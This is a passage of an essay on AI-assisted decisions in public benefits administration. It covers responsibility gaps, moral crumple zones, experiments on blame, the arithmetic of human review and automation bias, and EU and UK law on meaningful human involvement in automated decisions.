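A forecast of next month's inflation will be right or wrong next month, whatever anyone thinks of the forecaster. The organisers can ask hundreds of such questions and add up the scores. It may take years to learn whether a research proposal was any good, and a proposal that nobody funds may never be tested. Even when the research is done, researchers can disagree about whether the result was worth having.

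Baig and colleagues therefore had to use human judgement as the correct answer. If a model judged proposals better than the experts did, it would disagree with them wherever they were wrong, and each disagreement would count as a mistake. A low score shows that a model does not share the experts' judgement, but it is good evidence of poor judgement only if the experts are usually right. Their agreement with each other was just 53% before they discussed the proposals and before Baig and colleagues filtered out the less confident ratings.

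People should defer to a system according to its record on the particular kind of question. A system that has proved famous theorems may not know which research is worth doing, and this is the first situation in which Lange tells users to withhold deference.

The benefits decision contains questions of both kinds. Judging whether the applicant will still need help with washing in a year's time requires a forecast. The agency could test the model on such questions by visiting a random sample of past applicants, including people it had refused. If the model did better than the officers, they would have good reason to accept its answers over their own.

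A visit could not establish how much weight to give a sister's word when the doctor's reports stop. The agency might compare the model's recommendations with appeal tribunals' rulings, but that would measure agreement with another group of people, and only in cases that someone had the energy to appeal.

A supporter of the model could fairly reply that nobody has tested the officers on this question either. If neither has a record, Raz's thesis gives an officer no reason to replace her judgement with the model's, so the decision stays with her by default, which is a weak reason to trust her. The agency could at least give the same files to several officers without telling them, and publish how often they disagree alongside the model's result.

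## Whether anyone remains responsible when a machine decides

An agency that let the more accurate model decide all 40,000 of its claims would still get 2,800 wrong every year. The people it wrongly refused would want to know whom to blame, but according to one well-known argument, nobody may be to blame, even where an officer who made the same mistake would have been at fault.

### The argument for a gap

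Responsibility for an ordinary machine passes from its maker to its user. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, attributes this to the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do and so lets users control it. The manual can be unwritten, as it is for a candle. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

Matthias thinks learning machines break this arrangement, because nobody can say in advance what they will do. He describes office-tower lifts that learn from the flow of passengers. Idle lifts should wait on the 34th floor during a week-long conference there, but not after it ends. They learn this by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how they work. If a lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour and she misses an important meeting, the manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its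 own settings since leaving the factory.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its sensors work and nobody has given it a confusing order. It has reasons, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, but none that could justify the attack. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

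Together, the two philosophers' arguments run roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they were in a position to know what they were bringing about and had enough control over it.
2. Some harms come from choices by learning machines that the makers and users could neither predict nor control.
3. The makers and users are therefore not responsible for those harms.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
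5. There are no other candidates, so nobody is responsible.

Sparrow compares the makers of an autonomous weapon to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. The commander is harder to excuse, since commanders are held responsible for artillery shells that land off target. But Sparrow objects that this comparison treats a smart weapon like a shell that misses. If the weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks holding the commander responsible for its choice becomes unfair. He rules out holding the machine responsible because, he argues, responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires real suffering, of a kind we would regret inflicting on the innocent.

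He concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because respect for enemies requires that somebody answer for their deaths. Matthias, by contrast, thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must therefore find some legal and moral way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

A language model usually keeps the same internal settings between updates, so a benefits model would not drift as the lifts do. But Matthias's other reason still applies, since people can't directly read what a neural network has learned and must infer it from tests. Giving a person the final decision may not help either. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display marks other aircraft as friend or foe, and asks whether we could still hold the pilot responsible if the computer had supplied the wrong label.

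### Blame for taking a risk

Many critics of the idea that machine decisions leave no one responsible argue that makers and users do have the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer argue that familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed responsibility gaps, according to *In the loop, out of sync*, an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. People are reckless if they knowingly take an unjustified risk, and negligent if they overlook a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Neither fault requires them to foresee the particular harm, just as a drunk driver can be reckless without knowing whom he will hit.

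Suppose a hospital uses a triage tool to decide how urgently each patient needs to see a doctor. The tool wrongly sends one in every 1,000 urgent patients to the back of the queue, and the hospital sees 20,000 urgent patients a year. Nobody can predict which patients the tool will misjudge, but the hospital's board can expect about 20 of them a year. If a cheap second check would catch most of these mistakes and the board refuses to pay for it, the board is reckless, because it is running a known risk without a good enough reason. The board knows the risk from statistics, so they matter even though they are no guarantee against errors, which is Matthias's reason for dismissing them.

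Sparrow's own analogy also counts against him. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too young to answer for choices that their commanders do not control. He writes that nobody is responsible when child soldiers kill civilians, but that is hard to believe. A commander who gave rifles to ten-year-olds and sent them into a village would be to blame for the deaths there, largely because he knew he could not control what the children would do.

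Sparrow could reply that the commander is to blame for sending the children but not for each killing. This distinction matters in criminal law, where recklessly causing a death is often a lesser crime than murder. In the case of the surrendering soldiers, a court might be able to convict someone for recklessness, but this would be a lesser crime than the deliberate massacre a human pilot would have committed.

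Some harms will remain even when everyone is careful. A patient could still die from a mistake that nobody could reasonably have prevented, even if the hospital tested the tool thoroughly and paid for the second check. Simpson and Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), accept cases like this. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe their view, bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and society tolerates this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would require a new technology to reduce the total risk and keep the risk to each person as low as possible. Peter Königs challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when the gaps occur, and why anyone should worry about them if they do.

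Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that the comparison with bridges assumes what is in dispute. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge. But an automated car may depend on its driver, its manufacturer, two software companies, a licensing agency and data from thousands of other drivers, and what each should have checked is far from settled. Without a standard of care, it is hard to call anyone careless. This argument makes a better case for a gap than Matthias's claim that learning machines are unpredictable in principle. It also suggests that many gaps are temporary, because regulators can write standards and courts can develop them case by case.

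### Taking responsibility without control

Other critics argue that some kinds of responsibility do not depend on earlier knowledge and control. In "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that holding someone responsible involves more than blame or punishment. People also ask for explanations, complain, demand changes and withdraw their trust. A patient's family can respond to a hospital in all these ways before anyone knows whether a member of staff was at fault.

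Maximilian Kiener holds that people can choose to take responsibility, in the sense of making themselves answerable, much as they take on an obligation by making a promise. For example, a commander could declare before a mission that he would answer for whatever the weapon did. He would then owe an explanation to the relatives of soldiers it killed, even if he could not have foreseen the attack. Kiener's idea of taking responsibility is more demanding than Fischer and Ravizza's, which mainly concerns how people see their own behaviour.

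Kiener's proposal gives the relatives someone to question, but it does not make the commander guilty. It also relies on volunteers. An agency could write into its officers' contracts that they accept responsibility for the model's letters, and few officers could realistically refuse. Their consent would protect the people who chose the model, so the proposal needs some limit on who may take responsibility for what.

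In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, Trystan Goetze argues that some people have a duty to take responsibility for what automated systems decide. Parents apologise for a child's bad behaviour and clean up the mess, although they did not control the child and are not to blame in the way they would be if they had done it themselves. Goetze explains this by "moral entanglement", a relationship in which part of a person's identity is so closely tied to someone or something else that it is unclear where their own agency ends. Developers and the employees who deploy and maintain their systems are entangled with those systems through their profession. Goetze says they should explain a system's decisions, apologise for its mistakes and repair the damage, and replace the system if nobody can explain its decisions.

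Entanglement is a matter of degree, and Goetze admits that the theory needs more detail. A company that sells a benefits model is closely entangled with it, but a temporary worker who once labelled some of the training data hardly is. Goetze presents the duty as an addition to formal rules, such as the strict liability that Helen Nissenbaum proposed for software developers in the 1990s. Strict liability lets victims get compensation without anyone settling who is to blame.

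### Blaming the machine or the organisation

In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue that a machine can sometimes be responsible for what it does. They compare two taxi drivers. Travis, a human who cares only about profit, finds a man lying in the road in a narrow lane at night. He runs the man over because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal is also to maximise profit, does the same for the same reasons. They argue that if Travis's indifference makes him blameworthy, Tesber's indifference makes it blameworthy too.

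Altehenger and colleagues rely on a theory by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, in which someone is blameworthy if they behave as they do because they lack a desire for what is right. They answer the objection that a taxi such as Tesber has desires only as a figure of speech by going through the main theories of desire. Some theories identify a desire with a disposition to act, others with the state of a system that learns from rewards, and Tesber could have a desire in either sense. Only a theory that ties desires to feelings gives clear grounds for doubt, and even there they think the question is open.

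They also have to show that the missing desire explains the death. It makes sense to say that crops failed because the rains did not come, since the rains could easily have come, but not that they failed because aliens did not grant every creature eternal life. Similarly, Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing people, and it would then have stopped.

But this also makes the designers the obvious people to blame, if they could easily have built a taxi that avoided killing people and instead built one that cared only about profit. The example therefore does little to show that we need to blame machines to close a responsibility gap. Altehenger and colleagues mean blameworthiness in the sense of attributability, so people can fittingly call Tesber ruthless and disapprove of it. They do not claim that it deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation, though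 the dead man's family would probably want somebody to be punished and to explain what happened.

The argument for a gap also assumes that only individual people and the machine could be responsible. Many philosophers think that organisations can be responsible too. A hospital can explain a decision, apologise, pay compensation and change its rules, even if no single employee was at fault. Sparrow's test would exclude the hospital because a hospital cannot suffer. Yet courts often fine companies, and few people find this senseless, which suggests that the test is too strict. Organisations still create gaps of their own through the problem of many hands, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out is older than AI.

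### Gaps worth having

John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist, and in "Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps" (2022) he argues that some of them are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option involves a serious moral loss. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it will let someone die whatever she does, and she may feel guilty for years. If a machine made the choice, she would not have to feel that guilt, and the dead patient's family would not be angry at her.

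Susienka would probably object that the patient who dies is owed a decision by someone who feels how serious it is. Danaher's argument is more attractive if the doctor's guilt helps nobody, as when the reasons favour neither patient and she could not have chosen better. But delegation may only move the choice, because somebody has to decide whether the machine should favour younger patients, favour those with the best chance of survival, or pick at random. A committee that sets the rule in advance will find it less painful than choosing between two patients in front of it, but it is still answerable for the rule.

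### Explanations, control and vulnerability

Several philosophers think that the search for someone to blame has hidden other problems. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who is fairly open to blame | A car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to each other | A doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to her patient |
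| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their actions to the public | A government that bases decisions on a private company's system |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and can fulfil it | Managers who look only at a system's technical benefits |

What Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call moral accountability is close to Shoemaker's answerability. The benefits agency is most at risk of a gap in public accountability. They cite Virginia Eubanks's account of private contractors who could not or would not explain the failures of systems that some American states used to allocate welfare. The fourth gap can open long before any harm occurs. For example, soldiers may know that they must use a weapon lawfully but lack the training to resist a superior who wants them to use it differently.

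One of these gaps can exist without the others. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, argues that there are gaps in accountability and active responsibility, but not in culpability. This is plausible for many real systems. If the hospital's board recklessly refused to pay for a second check, the family of a patient who died would know whom to blame, but might never learn why the tool rated the patient as able to wait.

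Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp also deny that there are responsibility gaps. In their view, when a machine causes harm, either it was an accident and no one is to blame, or someone is indirectly responsible. They think the real problem is a control gap, meaning that people have less control over a system than they should. If a hospital cannot properly control its triage tool, that is bad even before anyone has died, and finding someone to blame afterwards would not fix it.

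In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp has since proposed replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two others. One covers cases in which it is hard to find out who is to blame, and the other covers cases in which the wrong people have control. The distinction is useful because the two problems call for different remedies. Good records would help an investigator find out who ignored a warning about the benefits model. They would not help if a software engineer had set the weight the model gives to relatives' statements when a policy official should have controlled that choice.

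Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant argued in 2024 that machdecisions create a responsibility gap because machines are not vulnerable to the people they affect. Someone who has hurt you can feel ashamed when you are angry with them, and may change as a result. A machine can make decisions that harm you, but your anger cannot affect it in this way. Vallor and Vierkant reject the view that the gap comes from machines' lack of knowledge and control, because research in cognitive science suggests that people also often do not know why they act as they do and control their behaviour less than they suppose. We still hold people responsible, partly because doing so helps them to become better agents.

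*Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024) argues that harm by an AI system can cause a second harm, because victims cannot make sense of their own resentment. This could happen whether or not anyone was to blame. An applicant who has lost her income may be furious with a letter, then with the officer who signed it, then with herself for being angry at someone who was only following a procedure. Telling her a year later that a manager had been negligent would not undo that harm.

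### Moral crumple zones

When an automated system fails, people who want someone to blame usually find someone. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase that Yeung used for those who get blamed, "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators thought it meant the valve was closed. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators.

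A crumple zone is in some ways the opposite of a responsibility gap, since people blame someone who does not deserve it. A gap can lead to a crumple zone if the public insists on blaming somebody when nobody is at fault. Perhaps more often, others are at fault, but the operator is blamed because they are easier to see.

*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) offers a way to calculate how much an operator contributes to an outcome, and applies it to control rooms where a strict procedure dictates the response to each automatic signal. These operators contribute almost nothing of their own, yet they may carry full legal responsibility for the result. The paper warns that this exposes them to unjustified liability and to self-blame.

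*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, by Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, reports that observers blamed a person more for a machine's mistakes when they knew the person could in theory have taken control. In another experiment, described in TU Delft's AiTech paper on meaningful human control in *AI and Ethics*, participants mainly blamed the driver for crashes of partly automated cars, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. An override button may therefore protect the company that adds it more than it protects users.

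### Whom people blame

Sparrow assumed that people would find it hard to take the idea of a morally responsible machine seriously. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this with his own example. They told 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a general who sends an aircraft to bomb a factory, but the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Some participants read that the pilot was human and others that it was an AI system, and all rated moral responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7.

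Participants thought the bombing equally wrong in both versions. They held the machine less responsible than the human pilot, but on average still rated it above the middle of the scale. They held the general more responsible when he sent a machine than when he sent a human, though not as responsible as the human pilot. The average rating for the pilot, human or machine, and the general together did not differ significantly between the versions. If laypeople agreed that such cases leave nobody responsible, their ratings for the machine and the general should have been close to 1.

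Kneer and Christen connect the result with Danaher's idea of a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. They fear that people will blame the wrong party, or that companies will encourage them to blame the machine. The second danger exists even if there are no responsibility gaps, because a negligent general or manufacturer could escape some of the blame they deserve.

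*In the loop, out of sync* reports two experiments on whether different forms of human control change these judgements. Participants read about a hospital's triage system that misclassifies a patient, who dies, and then rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operates it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it. The abstract names no authors, but Kneer may be involved, since Bauer (2026) announced in *Talk* that Kneer would present new data that March on the same forms of control.

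In the first experiment, with 260 people, the nurse either approved each decision (in the loop), could only step in (on the loop) or had no part in the process (out of the loop). Whether she approved each decision or could only step in made almost no difference to participants' ratings of anyone, although lawyers and philosophers emphasise that distinction. Removing her from the process changed participants' ratings of her a great deal, and their ratings of the IT staff and the board less. Ratings of the AI system stayed about the same in all three arrangements.

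The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions. When it didn't, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but did not hold the nurse any less responsible. They seem to have added blame at the top, whereas the abstract describes blame as shifting up the chain of decision-making. The effects were modest, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings for the IT staff and 3% for the board, once other factors are set aside.

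The nurse's ratings look like evidence of a moral crumple zone. If nobody understood what the system could do or where it was likely to fail, she didn't either, and that should partly excuse her. But blaming her was not necessarily unfair. If she could see that the patient was struggling to breathe, she should have acted, however badly other people had designed the tool. Whether she deserved blame depends on what she could see and do, and we learn little about that from knowing whether she was in or on the loop.

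Physical closeness to the harm may matter more to people than formal place in the process. In a scenario from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party tells another to make money, and the other independently decides to hack into banks. Participants put more blame on the party that did the hacking, whether it was the person or the AI.

### What would settle the dispute

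Experiments like these can correct philosophers' wrong guesses about what most people think. They can also show which employees are likely to become scapegoats and whether the public will accept a rule as fair, but they cannot show who deserves blame. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants blamed a medical system's user and its developer more if the patient died, although a worse outcome does not prove a worse decision. Kneer and Christen add that people may credit machines with intentions the machines lack.

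Some philosophers would give popular reactions a larger role. P. F. Strawson held that being responsible means being a proper target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. But even on his view the attitudes have to be appropriate, and people normally withdraw their resentment when they learn that someone could not have known or could not have helped it. A better experiment would therefore tell participants exactly what the nurse knew, how long she had and whether anyone would have listened to her, and test whether they based their blame on those facts.

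Investigations of real accidents would settle part of the dispute. Investigators could ask what each person involved knew, what they could have checked and whether they had the power to act on it. If investigators nearly always found that someone had been careless, Köhler, Roughley and Sauer would be right in practice. If they often found that people had died even though everyone involved had met a reasonable standard, the dispute would remain open.

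That argument would be about values. Imagine that nurses working alone make triage mistakes that kill 30 patients a year, half of them through carelessness. A carefully tested system kills ten, and nobody is to blame for any of those deaths. With the system, 15 fewer families a year would have someone they could fairly blame, but 20 more patients would live. Sparrow's principle that someone must answer for every death would be a poor reason to go back to the nurses, even if it holds in war. The hospital would still owe the ten families an explanation and compensation.

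The benefits agency could not defend itself in the same way if it simply switched the model on. It would know roughly how often the model was wrong, and it could let people appeal to an officer with the time and power to correct mistakes. If managers offered no appeal in order to save money, applicants would know that the managers were to blame.

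## Whether a person who reviews and signs really judges

An appeal to an officer is useful only if the officer judges the claim afresh. An officer who sees that the model recommended refusing the claim and looks for grounds to agree adds very little to the model's recommendation. Most accounts of responsible control share this weakness, because at some stage they rely on a person who can reject the machine's output.

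People often accept a machine's output when they shouldn't. Researchers call this tendency to check too little automation bias. Someone may follow a bad recommendation, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Governments were slow to allow for this. In 2022 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribed human oversight of algorithms. According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), Green argued that the policies often assumed people could do checking that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. He also thought the policies could give the public false reassurance about flawed systems.

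In March 2026 the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, published findings from its conversations with more than 30 employers about automated recruitment. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, it found that employers often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight. Even people paid to check AI's work may hand the checking to AI. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that several contractors hired to help train OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

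### The arithmetic of review

A diligent reviewer can also introduce more errors than they correct. In a hypothetical example, a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 950 right. A reviewer checks them all, corrects half of the 50 errors and wrongly overturns 3% of the 950 correct decisions. On average, that leaves 25 of the original errors and adds 28.5 new ones, raising the total from 50 to 53.5.

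Let *e* be the share of cases the system gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct results the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if *c* × *e* is greater than *w* × (1 − *e*). If *e* is 5%, *c* is 50% and *w* is 3%, the reviewer corrects errors in 2.5% of all cases but introduces them in 2.85%. To break even, the reviewer would have to correct 57% of the errors, or wrongly overturn no more than about 2.6% of the correct results.

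The same reviewer has very different effects on better and worse systems:

| Cases the system gets right, out of 1,000 | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 124 |
| 900 | 100 | 77 |
| 950 | 50 | 53.5 |
| 990 | 10 | 34.7 |

Real reviewers probably wouldn't keep the same rates throughout. Someone who rarely sees an error may learn to trust the system and overturn fewer results, but would then probably catch fewer errors too.

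Warning reviewers about automation bias may not help. Suppose a training course makes the reviewer more suspicious, so that they correct 70% of the errors but wrongly overturn 6% of the correct results. The total number of wrong results rises to 72. The reviewer needs to get better at telling correct results from wrong ones, and being more suspicious in general doesn't improve that skill.

Choosing which cases to review can help much more. Suppose the 1,000 cases are benefit claims. The system refuses 400 and approves 600, and 40 of its 50 errors are refusals. If the reviewer checks only the refusals, with the same skill as before, they correct 20 wrongful refusals and wrongly approve about 11 people. The total number of errors falls from 50 to about 41. Checking the approvals as well would correct five more errors but create about 18 new wrongful refusals.

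### Accuracy and authorship

An officer who signed all 1,000 letters without reading them would leave 50 errors, fewer than remained after the conscientious reviewer had read every file. An agency that cared only about accuracy and had to choose between these two should prefer the officer who doesn't read the letters.

The conscientious reviewer's work can still be defended as authorship. Each applicant gets a decision from someone who considered the claim and can answer for it, which some philosophers think people are owed when the stakes are high. It also means three or four more mistakes per 1,000 cases, or about 140 a year in an agency that handles 40,000 claims. Those mistakes might be worth accepting when a decision can ruin someone's life. But the agency would have to admit to them, and it couldn't also describe its reviewers as a safeguard against error.

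Crootof and colleagues, in a 2023 article that Crick discusses, point out that organisations put people into automated systems for different purposes. Some people are there to correct errors, others to provide justification or accountability, or to slow the process down deliberately. An arrangement that suits one purpose may be useless for another.

To reduce errors, an agency should send people the files that the model is most likely to get wrong and a person is most likely to get right. It can narrow reviewers' options if that prevents mistakes, and it might find that a second model checks some files better than a person does. None of these measures requires an officer to form a view of the whole claim.

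If a person is to be the author of every serious decision, a person has to make each one, including those the model almost certainly gets right. The officer should read the file before seeing any recommendation, choose among all the lawful outcomes and write down the main reason. The model can then check the officer's work and suggest a second look where its answer differs. If the officer changes their mind after rereading the sister's statement, the new decision is still theirs.

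Officers commonly get a finished letter and a button marked "approve". They see the file too late to form an independent view, and they spend most of the day on letters that didn't need checking.

### How having a choice affects the reviewer

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested what happens to people's sense of responsibility when a machine narrows their options. The 274 participants each watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. Ten seconds after an alarm, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

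In an experiment by Faas and colleagues, a simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six actions, four, two or only one. The AI never removed the correct action, but in the last round every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated their own responsibility, the AI's and its developer's on a seven-point scale.

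People with only one option felt much less responsible than everyone else, but people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. A standard calculation from the published test statistic suggests that the number of options accounted for roughly 36% of the variation in the ranked ratings, a large effect. Ratings of the developer didn't differ significantly between the groups, and ratings of the AI differed only slightly.

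The group with one option also reported knowing less and having less influence on the outcome. The lower sense of influence is easy to understand, but it is odder that they reported knowing less, since everyone had the same training and the same information about the drone. Perhaps people who don't have to work out an answer feel less sure that they understood the question.

The one-option group also made the best and fastest decisions. People with two options were no more accurate than people with six. In this experiment, only the one-option restriction improved safety, and it left people almost nothing to decide. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should still require human oversight in such cases.

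The result doesn't justify taking choices away from reviewers in general, because this AI always left the correct action available. A person with a choice could therefore at best match the AI. If the AI sometimes removed the correct action, people confined to its recommendation couldn't correct the mistake.

The one-option group could veto the AI's recommendation, but did so only 22 times in about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that vetoes were rare because a veto meant doing nothing, which could not save the drone. An officer who can either sign a refusal or leave it unsigned while the queue grows has a similar veto. They might feel more responsible if they could just as easily approve the claim or ask the doctor for a new report.

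An employer could abuse this finding by adding a second button that no reasonable person would press. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices, which they consider neither effective nor a basis for responsibility. The volunteers in their experiment had little experience with drones and faced no real crash. The experiment measured how responsible they felt, so it can't establish how responsible they were.

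Feeling responsible doesn't guarantee that people pay attention, either. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on what influences drivers' decisions to take back control of a self-driving car. The more people trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of their surroundings to step in. They generally accepted responsibility for the car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take control. Intentions are only a rough guide to what drivers do, but managers would still learn little about officers' reviews by asking them whether they feel responsible for their decisions.

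### European law and the word "solely"

Lawmakers have tried for almost half a century to define when a decision is really a person's. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces this effort to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, now restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone.

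Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company can't avoid it by hiring someone to click "approve", because guidelines that EU regulators adopted in 2017 require human involvement to be meaningful. Companies can make fully automated decisions if a contract makes them necessary, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

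In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking these rules (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and drivers with persistently low ratings could lose their accounts permanently. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the authority found that Uber hadn't properly informed drivers or provided adequate human review. Uber said it would appeal.

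The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a less obvious case in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency whose scores banks use when deciding whether to lend to people. The agency can say that it only supplied a number, and the bank can say that one of its staff made the decision. The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By similar reasoning, the ranking produced by Susan's system might itself have been an automated decision against the 290 applicants whose files she never opened.

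It is harder to say how much influence from the score is too much. A careful lender will usually agree with an accurate score, so frequent agreement can't be the test. A better test is whether the lender would have decided differently about the same applicant if the score had been different. If the lender nearly always would have, the score determines the decision, whoever signs the letter. This applies the tracking test to the person instead of the machine.

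The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has proposed a different definition of meaningful oversight: active involvement that improves the quality of a system's decisions (EDPS, 2025). By that definition, the reviewer who read all 1,000 files did not provide meaningful oversight, because there were more errors after the review. The definition works well for error control, but it covers authorship only if "quality" includes more than accuracy.

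Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the design of high-risk AI systems as well as the people who oversee them. According to Crick, overseers should be aware of the system's limitations and of automation bias, and should be able to disregard, override or stop its output where appropriate. McClune says most global companies will have to comply by December 2027, and complains that nobody has said exactly how to do it or who the overseer should be. The power to override gives overseers regulative control but doesn't make them use their judgement.

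### Britain's definition of meaningful involvement

Britain loosened its rules on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR began to allow most significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards. Under the amended text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human ..." in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22A doesn't otherwise define meaningful involvement.

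That missing definition matters because the rights in Article 22C apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. The article entitles people to information about an automated decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. An agency that adds a weak review and persuades a court that it was meaningful would therefore owe the applicant fewer of these protections than an agency that openly lets the model decide.

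The rules are stricter for disability benefits because the files contain health data, which the law treats as a special category. Under Article 22B, an agency can't make a significant decision from such data by automated means alone unless it meets one of two conditions. The first is that the applicant has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data involved. The second is that the processing serves a substantial public interest and the decision is either required or authorised by law or necessary for a contract. If the agency in the benefits case were British and met neither condition, and its officers signed letters without reading them, its refusals could be unlawful even if they were all correct.

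Article 22D lets a minister specify, with Parliament's approval, cases in which human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful. The minister could declare that four minutes of review and a signature count as meaningful involvement. That would change the applicant's legal rights without changing how much the officer had judged the case.

The ICO has tried to fill in the details with *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance that will inform a statutory code. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming in November. According to a legal commentary published by Chambers, employers must ensure that a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has authority to change the outcome. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations are applying the idea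 of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

The most demanding version so far comes from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) calls for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. In a passage that Crick quotes, the committee says that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. It wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Someone who starts with the model's finished letter will struggle to do that, however honest they are. Crick adds that the reviewer needs permission and the practical power to act on their view in the time available.

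### The right question

English law had a duty to think properly before deciding long before it had rules about automated decisions. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this duty applies to officials who rely on AI. (He is not Aziz Huq, the critic of a general right to a human decision.)

The duty comes from a dispute over grammar schools in Tameside in the 1970s. A newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils for them before the new school year. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State doubted that the council could finish the selection in time and ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan for comprehensive schools.

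Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether the selection procedure would be satisfactory. The minister also hadn't established whether the council could choose pupils reasonably well without the teachers' help, so he hadn't informed himself adequately.

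The benefits officer makes the first of these mistakes by checking the letter for errors, when the law requires them to decide whether the woman qualifies for the benefit. A letter can be free of errors and still give the wrong answer. The officer also makes the second mistake if they don't open the file.

Samiul Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, officials should also inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much they must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily they rely on the system. But courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, questions whether that standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it can be, because once an authority relies heavily on a system, information about the system's reliability becomes central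 to a rational decision.

He may be right about the principle. But an authority could probably satisfy much of this duty for all its officers at once by testing the model thoroughly and telling them the results. That would be sensible, since no officer can test a model alone. However, the authority cannot use a general test to answer Lord Diplock's first question for a particular applicant.

Public law also forbids authorities to give up discretion that Parliament gave them. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a decision-maker who may choose among several outcomes would unlawfully "fetter" that discretion by setting up a process that only lets them accept or reject an algorithm's recommendation. The one-option group in the drone experiment faced the same kind of choice and felt much less responsible for what happened.

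### Five conditions

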